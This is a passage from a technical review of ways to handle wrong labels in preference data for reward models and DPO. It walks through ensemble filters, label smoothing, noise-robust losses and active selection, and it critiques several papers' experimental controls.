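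Suppose 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a filter flags 60% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. It flags 150 wrong labels and 75 right ones. Dropping these 225 pairs leaves 775, of which 100 are wrong, so the noise rate falls from 25% to about 13%. Reversing the 225 labels instead of dropping them corrects 150 and makes 75 wrong, which leaves 175 wrong labels among 1,000, or 17.5%.

Dropping suspect pairs leaves cleaner labels than reversing their labels does, but fewer pairs. The table shows how many clean pairs the 1,000 noisy ones are equivalent to after each treatment, using the (1 − 2ε)² formula for random flips on close pairs.

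| Wrong labels at the start | No filter | Drop flagged pairs | Reverse flagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 427 | 423 |
| 10% | 640 | 698 | 548 |
| 5% | 810 | 797 | 593 |

Dropping flagged labels and reversing them work about equally well on very noisy data. On cleaner data, dropping makes little difference, but reversing does real damage because most of the flagged labels were right. With this filter, reversing lowers the noise rate only if more than 14% of the original labels are wrong. Estimates for HH-RLHF alone range from 10% to about 40%, so a developer's data could easily fall below that threshold.

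A convincing trial of a filter compares the filtered data with a random subset of the same size, or at least keeps the number of training steps equal. A smaller dataset means fewer training steps, and a reward model that trains for too long can memorize wrong labels, so a filtered dataset might produce a better model simply because training ended sooner. Random removal might help in the same way, even though removing 225 pairs at random would leave the equivalent of 194 clean pairs instead of 250.

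### Finding suspicious labels with ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, built a filter from ten reward models. Each was based on Llama 2 7B and trained on the same HH-RLHF pairs in a different random order. For each pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten reward margins, and they call the mean the preference strength. When the mean is negative, the models on average score the rejected response higher.

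Three of their examples show the range of mean margins. When the prompt asked for a singer's home address and the chosen response was a refusal, the mean margin was 9.16. When both responses were clarifying questions about a running routine, it was 0.003. For two answers about how to study for a test, it was −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so the models clearly favored the response the annotator had rejected.

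About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean preference strength, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. To check whether the labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs, sorted these by preference strength, and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest preference strength, 54.4% in the group near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest.

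A strongly negative margin is therefore a good sign of a wrong label, but a slightly negative one is not. The group with the lowest margins makes up only about 3% of the held-out pairs. If GPT-4's disagreement falls steadily from 84% in that group to 46% where the margin reaches zero, about 65% of the labels with negative margins are wrong. That is close to the 67% in the example above, where dropping the pairs and reversing their labels worked about equally well.

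GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge. If GPT-4 and the reward models both favor longer answers, they will agree on the wrong answer in pairs where the annotator was right to choose the shorter one.

### Training on the weakest and strongest pairs

Wang and colleagues divided the training set into ten equal groups by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two groups with the weakest preferences did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two groups were right about half the time. The other six models were all useful, though the one trained on the strongest preferences was not the best.

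The below-chance result for the weakest 20% doesn't prove that their labels are wrong, because it follows partly from how the researchers selected them. Even if every label in a set of pairs were random, a new model trained on the labels that contradicted the ten models would learn the opposite of what those ten had learned. Since the ten predict held-out labels better than chance, the new model would do worse than chance. The same would happen if the weakest labels came from a minority of annotators with different tastes.

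Reversing the labels in the two weakest groups and training on those groups again improved accuracy on held-out pairs, so the pairs contain usable information. The caveat about selection applies here too, because the reversed labels match the preferences of the ten models and the new model mostly learns to imitate them. The *RLTHF* experiment described earlier gives better evidence for reversing labels, since doing so improved the policies as well.

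In the strongest group, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning superficial patterns. For example, a model can tell a refusal from an answer that gives someone's address just by recognizing a few stock phrases.

All ten groups were the same size, so the differences between them don't come from the amount of data. But Wang and colleagues don't describe comparing the groups with a randomly chosen tenth of the data, and they don't compare the dataset left after removing the weakest pairs with a random sample of the same size.

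### Softer labels and adaptive margins

Label smoothing is a milder treatment than reversal. It replaces the ordinary loss with

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\sigma(-m)$$

where m is the reward margin and α is the probability that the label is wrong. When the margin is zero, an ordinary label pushes the model with a strength of 0.5. With α at 0.4, the strength falls to 0.1. The label still pushes in the same direction, but only a fifth as hard. Smoothing also stops the model from becoming overconfident, because the loss is lowest at a finite margin, which is 2.2 when α is 0.1.

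On the weakest tenth of the data, smoothing and reversal both reduced the harm. On the strongest tenth, smoothing kept the training loss from collapsing and clearly improved the model. Smoothing did almost nothing for the pairs ranked between 30% and 40% from the bottom, because their labels are close to random and softening them doesn't show which response is better.

Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive margin, which asks for a larger difference in score on pairs with a higher preference strength μ:

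$$L = -\log\sigma(m-\mu)$$

(The formula in the paper puts μ outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training, presumably by mistake.)

The effect is clearest for a model that gives each pair exactly the average margin of the ten. With the ordinary loss, the pair about the singer's address has almost no influence, because its margin of 9.16 is so large, while the suspicious pair about studying has nearly full influence, 0.997. With the adaptive margin, both have an influence of 0.5. The method thus halves the influence of the suspicious label, but it also keeps widening the gap on the singer pair, which the model already gets right.

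Adding the margin improved accuracy when Wang and colleagues trained on the full dataset. Meta used a similar term in the reward model for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit diminished as the dataset grew.

### Which test set shows the benefit

Wang and colleagues then compared five reward models trained on the full dataset. They used the ordinary loss for the first and added only the adaptive margin for the second. For the third, they reversed the suspicious labels, and for the fourth, they reversed them and added the margin. For the fifth, they smoothed the labels with negative preference strength and added the margin.

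On the original held-out labels, the two models trained without treating suspicious labels did best. Their accuracy peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then declined. At the stated batch size, this is close to the end of the first pass through the data, which suggests that the models began to memorize labels on the second pass. Their accuracy fluctuated a good deal on the pairs that GPT-4 relabeled and on those where GPT-4 agreed with the original label. The three models trained with treated labels were stable on every test set and better overall.

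A developer with only the original labels would have concluded that treating suspicious labels made the reward model worse. Wang and colleagues think the untreated models were fitting the noise in the original labels. That is plausible, since the models differed mainly on held-out pairs with low preference strength, where the original labels are least reliable. But the conclusion depends on trusting GPT-4 over the annotators.

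Training a policy against each reward model provides a more useful test. The researchers did this using PPO without a KL penalty. The policy's divergence from its starting point rose steadily with the three treated models, but rose sharply late in training with the two untreated ones. In GPT-4's evaluation, all four alternatives to the ordinary reward model led to clearly better responses to harmful prompts and a smaller improvement on ordinary requests.

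This evaluation used only 100 prompts of each kind, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was incomplete and they tested only one model size. The model with the margin alone also improved on harmful prompts, so the treatment of wrong labels can't account for all of the improvement. Reversing or smoothing labels keeps every pair, so at least the amount of data was the same in this comparison.

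### Filtering by the size of the quality gap

Gao and colleagues tested a simpler filter on policies trained with DPO. They used the logistic function to convert the difference in gold reward between two responses into a probability, and kept only the pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, for example, requires a reward gap of at least 1.39. The filter must have ignored which response the noisy label favored, because filtering didn't change the noise rate when the wrong labels were random flips. Comparing the labels with the gold rewards would have revealed every flip.

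The filter therefore removes close pairs, which helps only if those pairs have more wrong labels, as they do with the temperature scheme and the simulated AI judge. In the dialogue task, at the temperature that makes 20% of all labels wrong, 41% of labels are wrong when the gap is 0.2, but only 7% when it is 1.39. A threshold of 0.8 therefore lowers the noise rate from 20% to less than 7%.

With these two kinds of noise, this threshold improved the win rate on both tasks at every noise rate Gao and colleagues tested, even though it removed more than half of the pairs. At a threshold of 0.99, too few pairs remained and the policies got worse. The filter didn't help against random flips at any threshold.

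The researchers did not replace the pairs they removed, because a developer with a fixed budget couldn't either. They describe no comparison with random removal, which would test whether training on fewer pairs is enough to improve performance. The runs with random flips are some evidence that it isn't, because in those runs the filter shrank the dataset without lowering the noise rate, and performance did not improve.

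The main limitation is that the filter used the gold reward model to measure the gap. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the gap with a reward model trained on the noisy labels, and the estimates would be worst for the kinds of response that annotators misjudge.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also recommend keeping pairs with a large difference in reward. They calculate the mean squared error between the reward model's expected loss and its loss on the training data, and find that this error is lower when the differences are large and consistent. In experiments with three open models, filtering by this difference made reward models more accurate and improved the policies trained with them. It also improved policies trained with DPO. The abstract doesn't include the sizes of these gains or a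 comparison with a random subset.

The theoretical argument is weaker than it may seem. If the reward model's margin equals the true gap D, and the better response wins with probability p, the variance of the loss on one pair is

$$D^2\,p(1-p)$$

This expression also gives the information in a pair in the one-feature example from the theory section, so the pairs with the most predictable loss are also the least informative. The variance argument therefore does not show that pairs with a very large gap make good training data. They may still be better in practice because their labels are more often right.

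### Filters that developers use

Large developers filter pairs in much the same way. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that annotators rated the strength of their preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". For both its reward model and DPO, Meta kept the pairs in the top two levels and discarded those with "similar" responses. Here "similar" evidently means similar in quality, as judged by the annotator, not in wording.

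A rule like this also discards more data as the policy improves. Two answers from a weak model often differ clearly in quality, but a strong model may give two good answers, and then most comparisons fall in the bottom two levels.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA had several annotators score each pair on a scale from −3 to 3. It averaged the three most similar scores and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This protects against one careless annotator, but it can hide real disagreement. If five people give scores of 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, the first three average 2.3, a clear preference, although two of the five preferred the other response.

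Neither company reports comparing its filter with removing the same number of pairs at random, so the popularity of these filters is not much evidence that they work.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes curation on a much larger scale. People verified labels for part of a collection of 40 million pairs, and language models then curated the rest using these verified examples as a guide. Skywork trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million pairs that remained. Based on its experiments, the paper attributes the results to both the quality of the curation and the amount of data. The main advantage over the ten-model filter is that people checked some of the labels, so the standard for a good label doesn't come entirely from models trained on unchecked ones.

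### Learning how much each pair should count

A filter gives each pair a weight of either zero or one. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn a continuous weight from a small set of trusted pairs, the target set:

1. Give every training pair a weight of 1 and train the reward model.
2. Measure its loss on the target set.
3. Calculate how that loss would change if each training pair had counted slightly more. This requires differentiating through the training steps.
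4. Raise the weight of pairs that would lower the loss, reduce the weight of those that would raise it, and repeat.

Most of the experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and about 156,000 human preferences from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. One target set contained math, science and programming pairs, with labels from qualified annotators or based on mathematical correctness. Without weighting, the reward model's loss on separate test pairs from the same source was 0.663. A model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing useful for these pairs. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557.

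Much of this gain probably comes from relevance, since a correctly labeled comparison of two poems doesn't help a reward model judge proofs. Adding 10,000 examples of bot and adversarial activity to the human data was a better test of label quality. It raised the test loss, especially when there was little human data. Weighting undid this increase in almost all cases, and the weights of the bot examples fell during training.

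Driss and colleagues also relabelled the human-labelled pairs with Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the original labels 68% of the time. Without weights, 45,000 human labels worked better than 110,000 Gemini labels or the two sets combined. With weights, the combined set was best. This suggests that adding noisy AI labels to human ones can help if the developer has a trusted set for choosing among them.

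Their controls are better than most in this literature. They compared the weights with three methods that estimate each pair's effect on the target loss and keep only the best pairs. They repeated the retained pairs until the dataset was back to its original size, to keep the number of training steps equal, and trained on a random subset of each size as a control. The best of the three methods, TRAK, had a loss of 0.619 when it kept 90% of the pairs, compared with 0.578 for the weights in the same experiment.

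When the three methods kept only 10% of the pairs, their losses were between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. This may be partly because the number of training steps was held equal, so each retained pair appeared ten times and the model could memorize it. Keeping the steps equal removes one confounding factor but introduces this repetition as another, so the comparison with random subsets matters.

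Driss and colleagues tested whether trusted pairs would be more useful as ordinary training data than for learning the weights, by dividing a fixed number of pairs between the two uses in different ways. For every total they tried, using 250 pairs to learn the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them.

Differentiating through training takes a lot of compute. On about 77,000 pairs, weighting took 58 GPU-hours before it offered a better trade-off between compute and loss than the alternatives. However, weights learned with the small model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A simple formula that predicts a pair's weight from its text embedding also worked on new pairs, so a developer wouldn't need to repeat the procedure for each dataset.

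The weights can also overfit the target set. With all the human data and a target set of 3,000 expert-level prompts, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it. Most of the results are also reported as loss, which can fall when a model becomes less overconfident, even if it ranks responses no better.

In one experiment that does measure ranking, Driss and colleagues ranked chatbots by the average reward of their responses and compared the result with Arena's ranking. Across nine tests on held-out chatbots, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights chosen to lower the ordinary loss, and 0.95 with weights chosen to improve the ranking.

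### Sampling better responses

A developer can also try to produce more useful pairs instead of repairing an existing dataset. One way is to sample the two responses from different models. Meta did this for Llama 3, using models with different training data and strengths. This makes the responses more varied, but if one model's responses usually win, the reward model can learn to recognize that model's style. The DCRM experiments showed the same problem in policies.

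*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) gets a larger quality gap from a single policy. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, an existing reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair. The researchers add these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model on both. They report an improvement similar to that from adding the same amount of human preference data. Because the method enlarges the dataset, this comparison is the relevant control for size.

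A reward model can improve by training on its own labels, probably because it is much more reliable when comparing its highest- and lowest-scored responses than when comparing random ones. Suppose its scores equal the true reward plus independent, normally distributed errors, and it picks the better response in 70% of random pairs. If it scores ten responses and labels the top-ranked one as better than the bottom-ranked one, that label is correct about 93% of the time.

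That calculation fails if the errors are systematic. If the reward model favors long answers, the best of ten will tend to be long and the worst short, so the longer answer will be the preferred one in nearly every new pair. The bias will then be stronger in these pairs than in randomly chosen ones.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection starts with a pool of unlabeled pairs and a limited labeling budget. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the most useful pairs are those in which the current model can't yet identify the better response. This seems to conflict with the filters above, which remove close pairs.

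Their method computes a confidence interval for the reward difference in each pair. If the estimated difference is 0.15 and the interval extends 0.35 to each side, it runs from −0.20 to 0.50 and would have to shrink by 0.20 on each side to exclude zero. If the estimate is 1.3 and the interval extends 1.0 to each side, it runs from 0.3 to 2.3. The second interval is much wider, but the better response is already clear. The algorithm selects the pair with the highest value of

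$$(\text{half-width of the interval}) - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

which is 0.20 for the first pair and −0.3 for the second.

Many earlier methods consider only the width, so they request labels for pairs whose winner is already known. Zhao and Jun give an example with d pairs that each depend on a separate feature. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a much smaller value, ε. A method based on width alone needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while theirs needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, this gives 10,000 labels compared with 200, before constant factors.

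The method was tested on HH-RLHF by training only a linear layer on embeddings from Gemma 2 2B. It was compared with five alternatives, including random selection, and every method chose pairs in batches of 50 and received the same number of labels. Averaged over 50 runs, the method had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. Uncertainty sampling, a popular rule that chooses the pairs with the smallest estimated difference, worked poorly at first but eventually caught up.

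The resulting reward models also chose better responses in a best-of-8 test, as scored by two public reward models. The new method did better than all five alternatives at each of three label budgets, but some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero. Unlike most of the filtering trials, these comparisons control for dataset size and random selection. It is unknown whether the advantage would hold if the reward model's whole network were trained.

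Using the same dataset, Wang and colleagues found that a reward model learned almost nothing from pairs with margins near zero. The results probably conflict because a small margin can mean two different things. In Wang and colleagues' pair about a running routine, ten fully trained models all gave margins close to zero, with a standard deviation of only 0.22, so there was little uncertainty left to resolve. Zhao and Jun look for pairs whose estimated difference is small but still very uncertain, and more labels can resolve that uncertainty.

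The new method also avoids pairs of near-identical responses. The width of the interval grows with the difference between the two responses' embeddings, so near-identical responses have a narrow interval and get a low priority. Uncertainty sampling doesn't avoid such pairs, which might be why it started slowly. The new method favors pairs that are close in estimated quality but different in content, in line with the information formula.

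Close pairs also contain distinctions that easy pairs don't. Two good medical answers may differ only in whether they mention a rare side effect, and a reward model won't learn that this matters from any number of comparisons between good answers and gibberish. Discarding every close pair risks leaving a reward model that can identify bad responses but can't rank good ones. The risk is greatest with PPO, which pushes the policy toward responses that are all fairly good.

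When annotators often mislabel pairs of similar responses, a developer can collect several labels for each pair instead of dropping it. If each label is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of five labels is right 84% of the time. Collecting five labels costs five times as much per pair, so it makes sense only for distinctions that matter.

### When the filter has the same bias as the labels

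A reward model trained on biased labels can flag correct labels as errors. If annotators choose the longer answer in 60% of the pairs in which the shorter one is better, reward models trained on these labels will probably learn to score the longer answer higher. The 40% of labels that are correct then have negative margins, and dropping or reversing them raises the error rate among these pairs from 60% to 100%.

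Using ten reward models doesn't prevent this, for the same reason that an ensemble doesn't protect a policy from a bias that all its members share.

Filters can also change the data in unintended ways. Driss and colleagues checked response lengths in the pairs that each selection method kept. The shorter response was the chosen one in 40% of all the human pairs, but in 81% of the pairs that the TracIn method kept when it retained only a tenth of them. The paper's main text describes the selected preferences as skewed toward longer responses, but these counts show the reverse. Driss and colleagues don't claim that this shift caused the high test loss, though it could easily train a reward model to score shorter responses higher.

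Two precautions take fairly little effort. The first is to score each pair with models that didn't train on it, as Cleanlab does, because a model that has memorized a wrong label will not flag it. The second is to have experts relabel a random sample of the flagged pairs without seeing the original labels. If two thirds of the flagged labels are wrong, a sample of 200 gives an estimate of that share with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to reverse the flagged labels, drop them or leave them alone. Relabelling will also expose a shared bias if the experts don't have it.

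## Trials of training objectives that allow for wrong labels

A developer can change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm, instead of filtering or relabelling the data. Such a loss always rests on an assumption about which labels are likely to be wrong. Researchers usually test these methods on labels they have flipped themselves, and a method can look very good when the flips match its assumption.

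### Corrections for a known flip rate

Suppose a bug swaps the labels on a random fraction ε of pairs, and the developer knows ε. If w is the labelled winner, l the labelled loser and m the reward of w minus the reward of l, the ordinary loss is L(w, l) = −ln σ(m). With the label swapped, the loss is L(l, w) = −ln σ(−m). The smoothed loss is the weighted average of the two, (1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w). Wang and colleagues applied it to suspicious pairs.

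Mitchell proposed smoothing for DPO in 2023. A year later, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed an unbiased loss in *Provably Robust DPO*, which subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

$$L_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a margin of 1, L(w, l) is 0.31 and L(l, w) is 1.31. If ε is 0.2, the smoothed loss is 0.51 and the unbiased loss is −0.02. The negative value is correct. When the bug reverses the label on this pair, the unbiased loss is 1.65, so the average unbiased loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which is the loss on the clean label. This average equals the clean loss at any margin, so on average the model trains as if no labels had been flipped.

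The negative value points to a stability problem. Since L(l, w) equals L(w, l) + m, the unbiased loss equals L(w, l) − mε/(1 − 2ε). With ε at 0.2, this loss falls by at least a third of a point for every extra point of margin, without limit. Right and wrong labels balance each other only if the training data contains both for the same pair or for similar pairs. In most datasets each pair has a single label, so a large network can memorize the labels and push every margin toward infinity, including the margins on wrong labels.

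The smoothed loss is stable but doesn't correct for the flips. If the true reward gap is 2 and the bug flips 20% of labels, the ordinary loss gives a margin of 0.99, the smoothed loss 0.56, and the unbiased loss the full 2. The smoothed loss gives the smallest margin because smoothing shrinks a margin that the flips have already shrunk.

The correction from the theory section, often called forward correction, also recovers the full gap. It replaces σ(m) with the probability of the observed label after flips:

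$$L_{\text{forward}} = -\ln\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\bigr]$$

This loss never goes below zero. The table shows how strongly one label pushes the margin upward under each loss, with ε at 0.2.

| Current margin | Ordinary | Smoothed | Unbiased | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
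| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

At a margin of −4, the model scores the response labeled as rejected well above the one labeled as preferred. Under the forward loss, such a label has almost no effect on training, which is useful if the label is wrong. But if the model is wrong, the label can hardly correct it, so the forward loss depends on a good initial model.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

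Developers rarely know ε, and with the unbiased loss, overestimating it is more dangerous than underestimating it. With the same gap of 2, if the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the margin settles at 1.30, which is still better than no correction. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the better response is labeled "chosen" 80.5% of the time. But if 20% of labels were flipped, even a response that always won would be labeled "chosen" only 80% of the time. No finite margin fits these labels, so the margin grows until training stops.

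The unbiased loss also makes training noisier, because it multiplies the difference between the gradients from a right and a wrong label by 1/(1 − 2ε). That factor is 1.7 at a flip rate ε of 20%, 5 at 40%, and 10 at 45%. The smoothed loss is more forgiving, because the margin that minimizes it is finite for any ε above zero.

Some trials have used these losses on datasets without added flips, so the only wrong labels are natural ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* includes smoothed and unbiased DPO among its baselines, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. On UltraFeedback, accuracy was 68.2% with ordinary DPO, 67.2% with the smoothed loss and 70.1% with the unbiased one, while win rates over the starting policy differed by at most 1.4 points. On HH_Golden, the unbiased loss lowered the win rate from 87.0% to 77.3%, as one might expect if the flip rate was overestimated.

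In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested label smoothing, which assumes the same flip rate for every pair. They used reward models built from two small Gemma models, each trained on either 40,000 or 400,000 unaltered preference pairs. Smoothing changed accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 0.6 points. It lowered the RewardBench score by 3.4 points in one case and raised it by 0.9 to 2.4 points in the other three. These results give little sign that assuming a single flip rate helps much with natural errors.

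### Estimating a flip probability for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which uses the forward loss but gives every pair its own flip probability ε. A logistic regression predicts ε from six numbers: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities, and implicit DPO rewards.

FA-DPO starts with ordinary DPO as a warm-up, then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy, keeping the other fixed each time. When a pair's estimated ε is 0.5, it has no influence on the policy. Above 0.5, the policy learns from the pair as if its label were reversed. FA-DPO therefore combines weighting, dropping and relabelling in one loss.

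The table shows the policy's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses on the UltraFeedback test set, again with the Pythia model.

| Added flips | DPO | Smoothed | Unbiased | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

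Flipping 40% of the preference labels in HH_Golden lowered DPO's accuracy from 98.9% to 58.6%, while FA-DPO's stayed at 98.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO reached 78.8% accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped and 78.9% when 40% were.

These results are better than random flips would allow, because flipping 40% of labels at random leaves at most 4% of the information, and no loss function can restore the rest. In this experiment, the flips were instead chosen by a logistic model with random starting weights and the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses. All pairs to which the model gave a flip probability above 0.8 were flipped, so every label in one region of the data was wrong and the rest were unchanged. A method that finds this region can recover all the information by flipping its labels back.

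In a harder test, FA-DPO was given only the length features, but its flip model still had the same logistic form as the one that produced the flips. Real annotators are unlikely to be wrong about every pair of a certain length. If they just guess on long answers, the best FA-DPO can do is ignore those pairs.

The runs with no added label flips are the only test on natural noise, and their results are mixed. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was 4.8 points more accurate than DPO, but its win rate was 66.9% against DPO's 67.0%. On HH_Golden, FA-DPO led by 0.7 points in accuracy and 1.7 in win rate. The win rates come from 1,000 prompts, so a difference of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't report results without added flips for its two larger models.

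FA-DPO also can't represent a bias toward one kind of response. All six features stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the flip model's input includes how much the lengths differ but not whether the longer response was preferred. If annotators often choose a long, wrong answer over a short, correct one but rarely make the opposite mistake, the method still has to give both kinds of pair the same flip probability.

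The paper's two theorems show that the policy converges to the right answer if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model converges if the policy's preferences are correct. Neither is correct at the start of training, so the theorems don't settle whether the method works in practice. The warm-up gets the process going. With 20% flips on HH_Golden, accuracy was 77–85% without it and 97–99% with it. If the warm-up had taught the policy the annotators' errors, the flip model would be learning from a policy with wrong preferences.

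### Leaving implausible labels unmatched

Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the labels that fit badly, without estimating a flip probability. It works on individual responses labeled good or bad, not on the pairs discussed in earlier sections.

The method borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the labels are the sources and the model's predictions are the destinations. Matching the label of response i to the prediction for response j costs

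$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(\text{label}_i,\ \text{prediction}_j)$$

where z is a fixed embedding of the prompt and response, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. A match is cheap if the two responses are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.

Suppose three nearly identical answers to the egg question each have a predicted probability of 0.9 of being good, but an annotator has labeled one of them bad. A fourth, very different answer has a predicted probability of 0.1 and is also labeled bad. The penalty for matching a label to a prediction is about 0.1 for each of the two "good" labels and for the fourth answer's label. For the odd "bad" label, the penalty is 2.3 if it is matched to a nearby prediction, and more than 5 if it is matched to the fourth answer's prediction and the squared distance between the two answers is 5. Ordinary optimal transport has to match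 all four labels, but partial transport matches only a chosen share. With a share of 75%, it leaves out the odd label, which then has no effect on the training step.

Pan and colleagues set the share to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates. They trained a small network on frozen embeddings from a public reward model and flipped 20% of the training labels. The table shows R², the fraction of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. ILDE, which smooths the labels, had the highest R² of the 15 noise-handling baselines.

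| Dataset | Ordinary training | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.772 |

R² and the other two accuracy measures in the paper depend on the model's confidence as well as its ranking. With 20% random flips, an ideal model trained with the ordinary loss predicts 0.8 for a response that is certainly good and 0.2 for one that is certainly bad. It ranks responses perfectly, but its mean squared error on clean labels is 0.04. SelectiveRM reduced squared error by between 0.013 and 0.032 compared with ordinary training, so rescaling the ordinary model's predictions could in principle have produced gains of that size. Pan and colleagues don't report how often either model ranks two responses correctly.

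They also tested which parts of the method matter. On PKU-SafeRLHF, full transport with the embedding distance reached an R² of 0.710, and partial transport without the distance reached 0.751. The second result is hard to explain because, without the distance, the method can match any label in a batch to any prediction, so shuffling the labels within the batch wouldn't change the loss. Such a model could learn only from the proportion of good labels in each batch, yet it did much better than ordinary training.

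The downstream test is more informative because GRPO normalizes the rewards, which removes most differences in confidence. Pan and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter policies for 20 steps and had DeepSeek-V3 judge how safely they answered harmful requests. Safety scores were higher with SelectiveRM's reward model than with the ordinary one on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 5.1 points for Qwen2.5 and 1.2 to 3.6 points for Llama 2. SelectiveRM beat ILDE by 0.5 to 1.3 points, about the size of the sampling error on benchmarks with 1,400 to 2,000 prompts.

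Pan and colleagues present SelectiveRM as a remedy for instance-dependent noise, but in their experiments they flip good labels at one fixed rate and bad labels at another, regardless of what the response contains. They also didn't test it on natural noise, because they didn't train on HH-RLHF or SHP. On HH-RLHF, their rule would leave out 39% of the labels, many of which are probably right.

Similar responses are a particular problem for this method. If a response gets one digit of a sum wrong and most similar responses in the batch are correct, its accurate "bad" label looks like an annotation error. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs clean labels to be more consistent among similar responses than noisy labels are, and that systematic noise could break this assumption. Deliberately flipped labels are even harder to handle, because an attacker can make them consistent with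 one another.

### Limiting what the model can learn

Regularization makes the model simpler or more conservative, which is meant to make errors harder to learn than real preferences. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong. When Gao and colleagues tried it in DPO, a stronger KL penalty didn't help and more dropout made performance worse.

Duan and colleagues had better results with a more elaborate form of regularization in a reward model. An ordinary reward model multiplies its internal features by weights, and both the features and the weights can be positive or negative. The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) instead uses 1,024 factors. Each response has a strength on every factor, each factor has a weight shared by all responses, and none of these numbers can be negative. The model multiplies each strength by the factor's weight and adds up the results to get the reward. For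 example, if a response has a strength of 2 on a factor with weight 1.5 and a strength of 3 on a factor with weight 0, those two factors add 3 to its reward.

BNRM treats the strengths and weights as random variables and learns a distribution for each. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a prior that favors small values, so most factors end up inactive. A feature that helps fit a few odd labels keeps a nonzero weight only if it also improves the fit on the rest of the data enough to offset the penalty. The preference loss is still the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, without a flip rate.

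With 40% of the labels in a 40,000-pair training set made noisy, BNRM beat an ordinary reward model by up to 16.7% and did about as well as the ordinary model did with 10–20% noise. But BNRM also beats the ordinary model without added noise. The table compares its advantage in both cases, treating the paper's percentages as percentage points.

| Base model and training pairs | Test | Advantage, no added noise | Advantage, 25% noise |
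|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Held-out pairs | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | Held-out pairs | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | RewardBench | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | RewardBench | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Only one of the six advantages is much larger with added noise, and two are smaller. BNRM therefore seems to be a better way to train a small reward model in general, including when labels are noisy. In the same paper, BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs matched the ordinary model trained on 20,000 on RewardBench, which may explain why it helps with noisy labels. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels leaves 40,000 close pairs with about as much information as 1,600 clean ones, so a method that works well with little data should also cope well with many flips.

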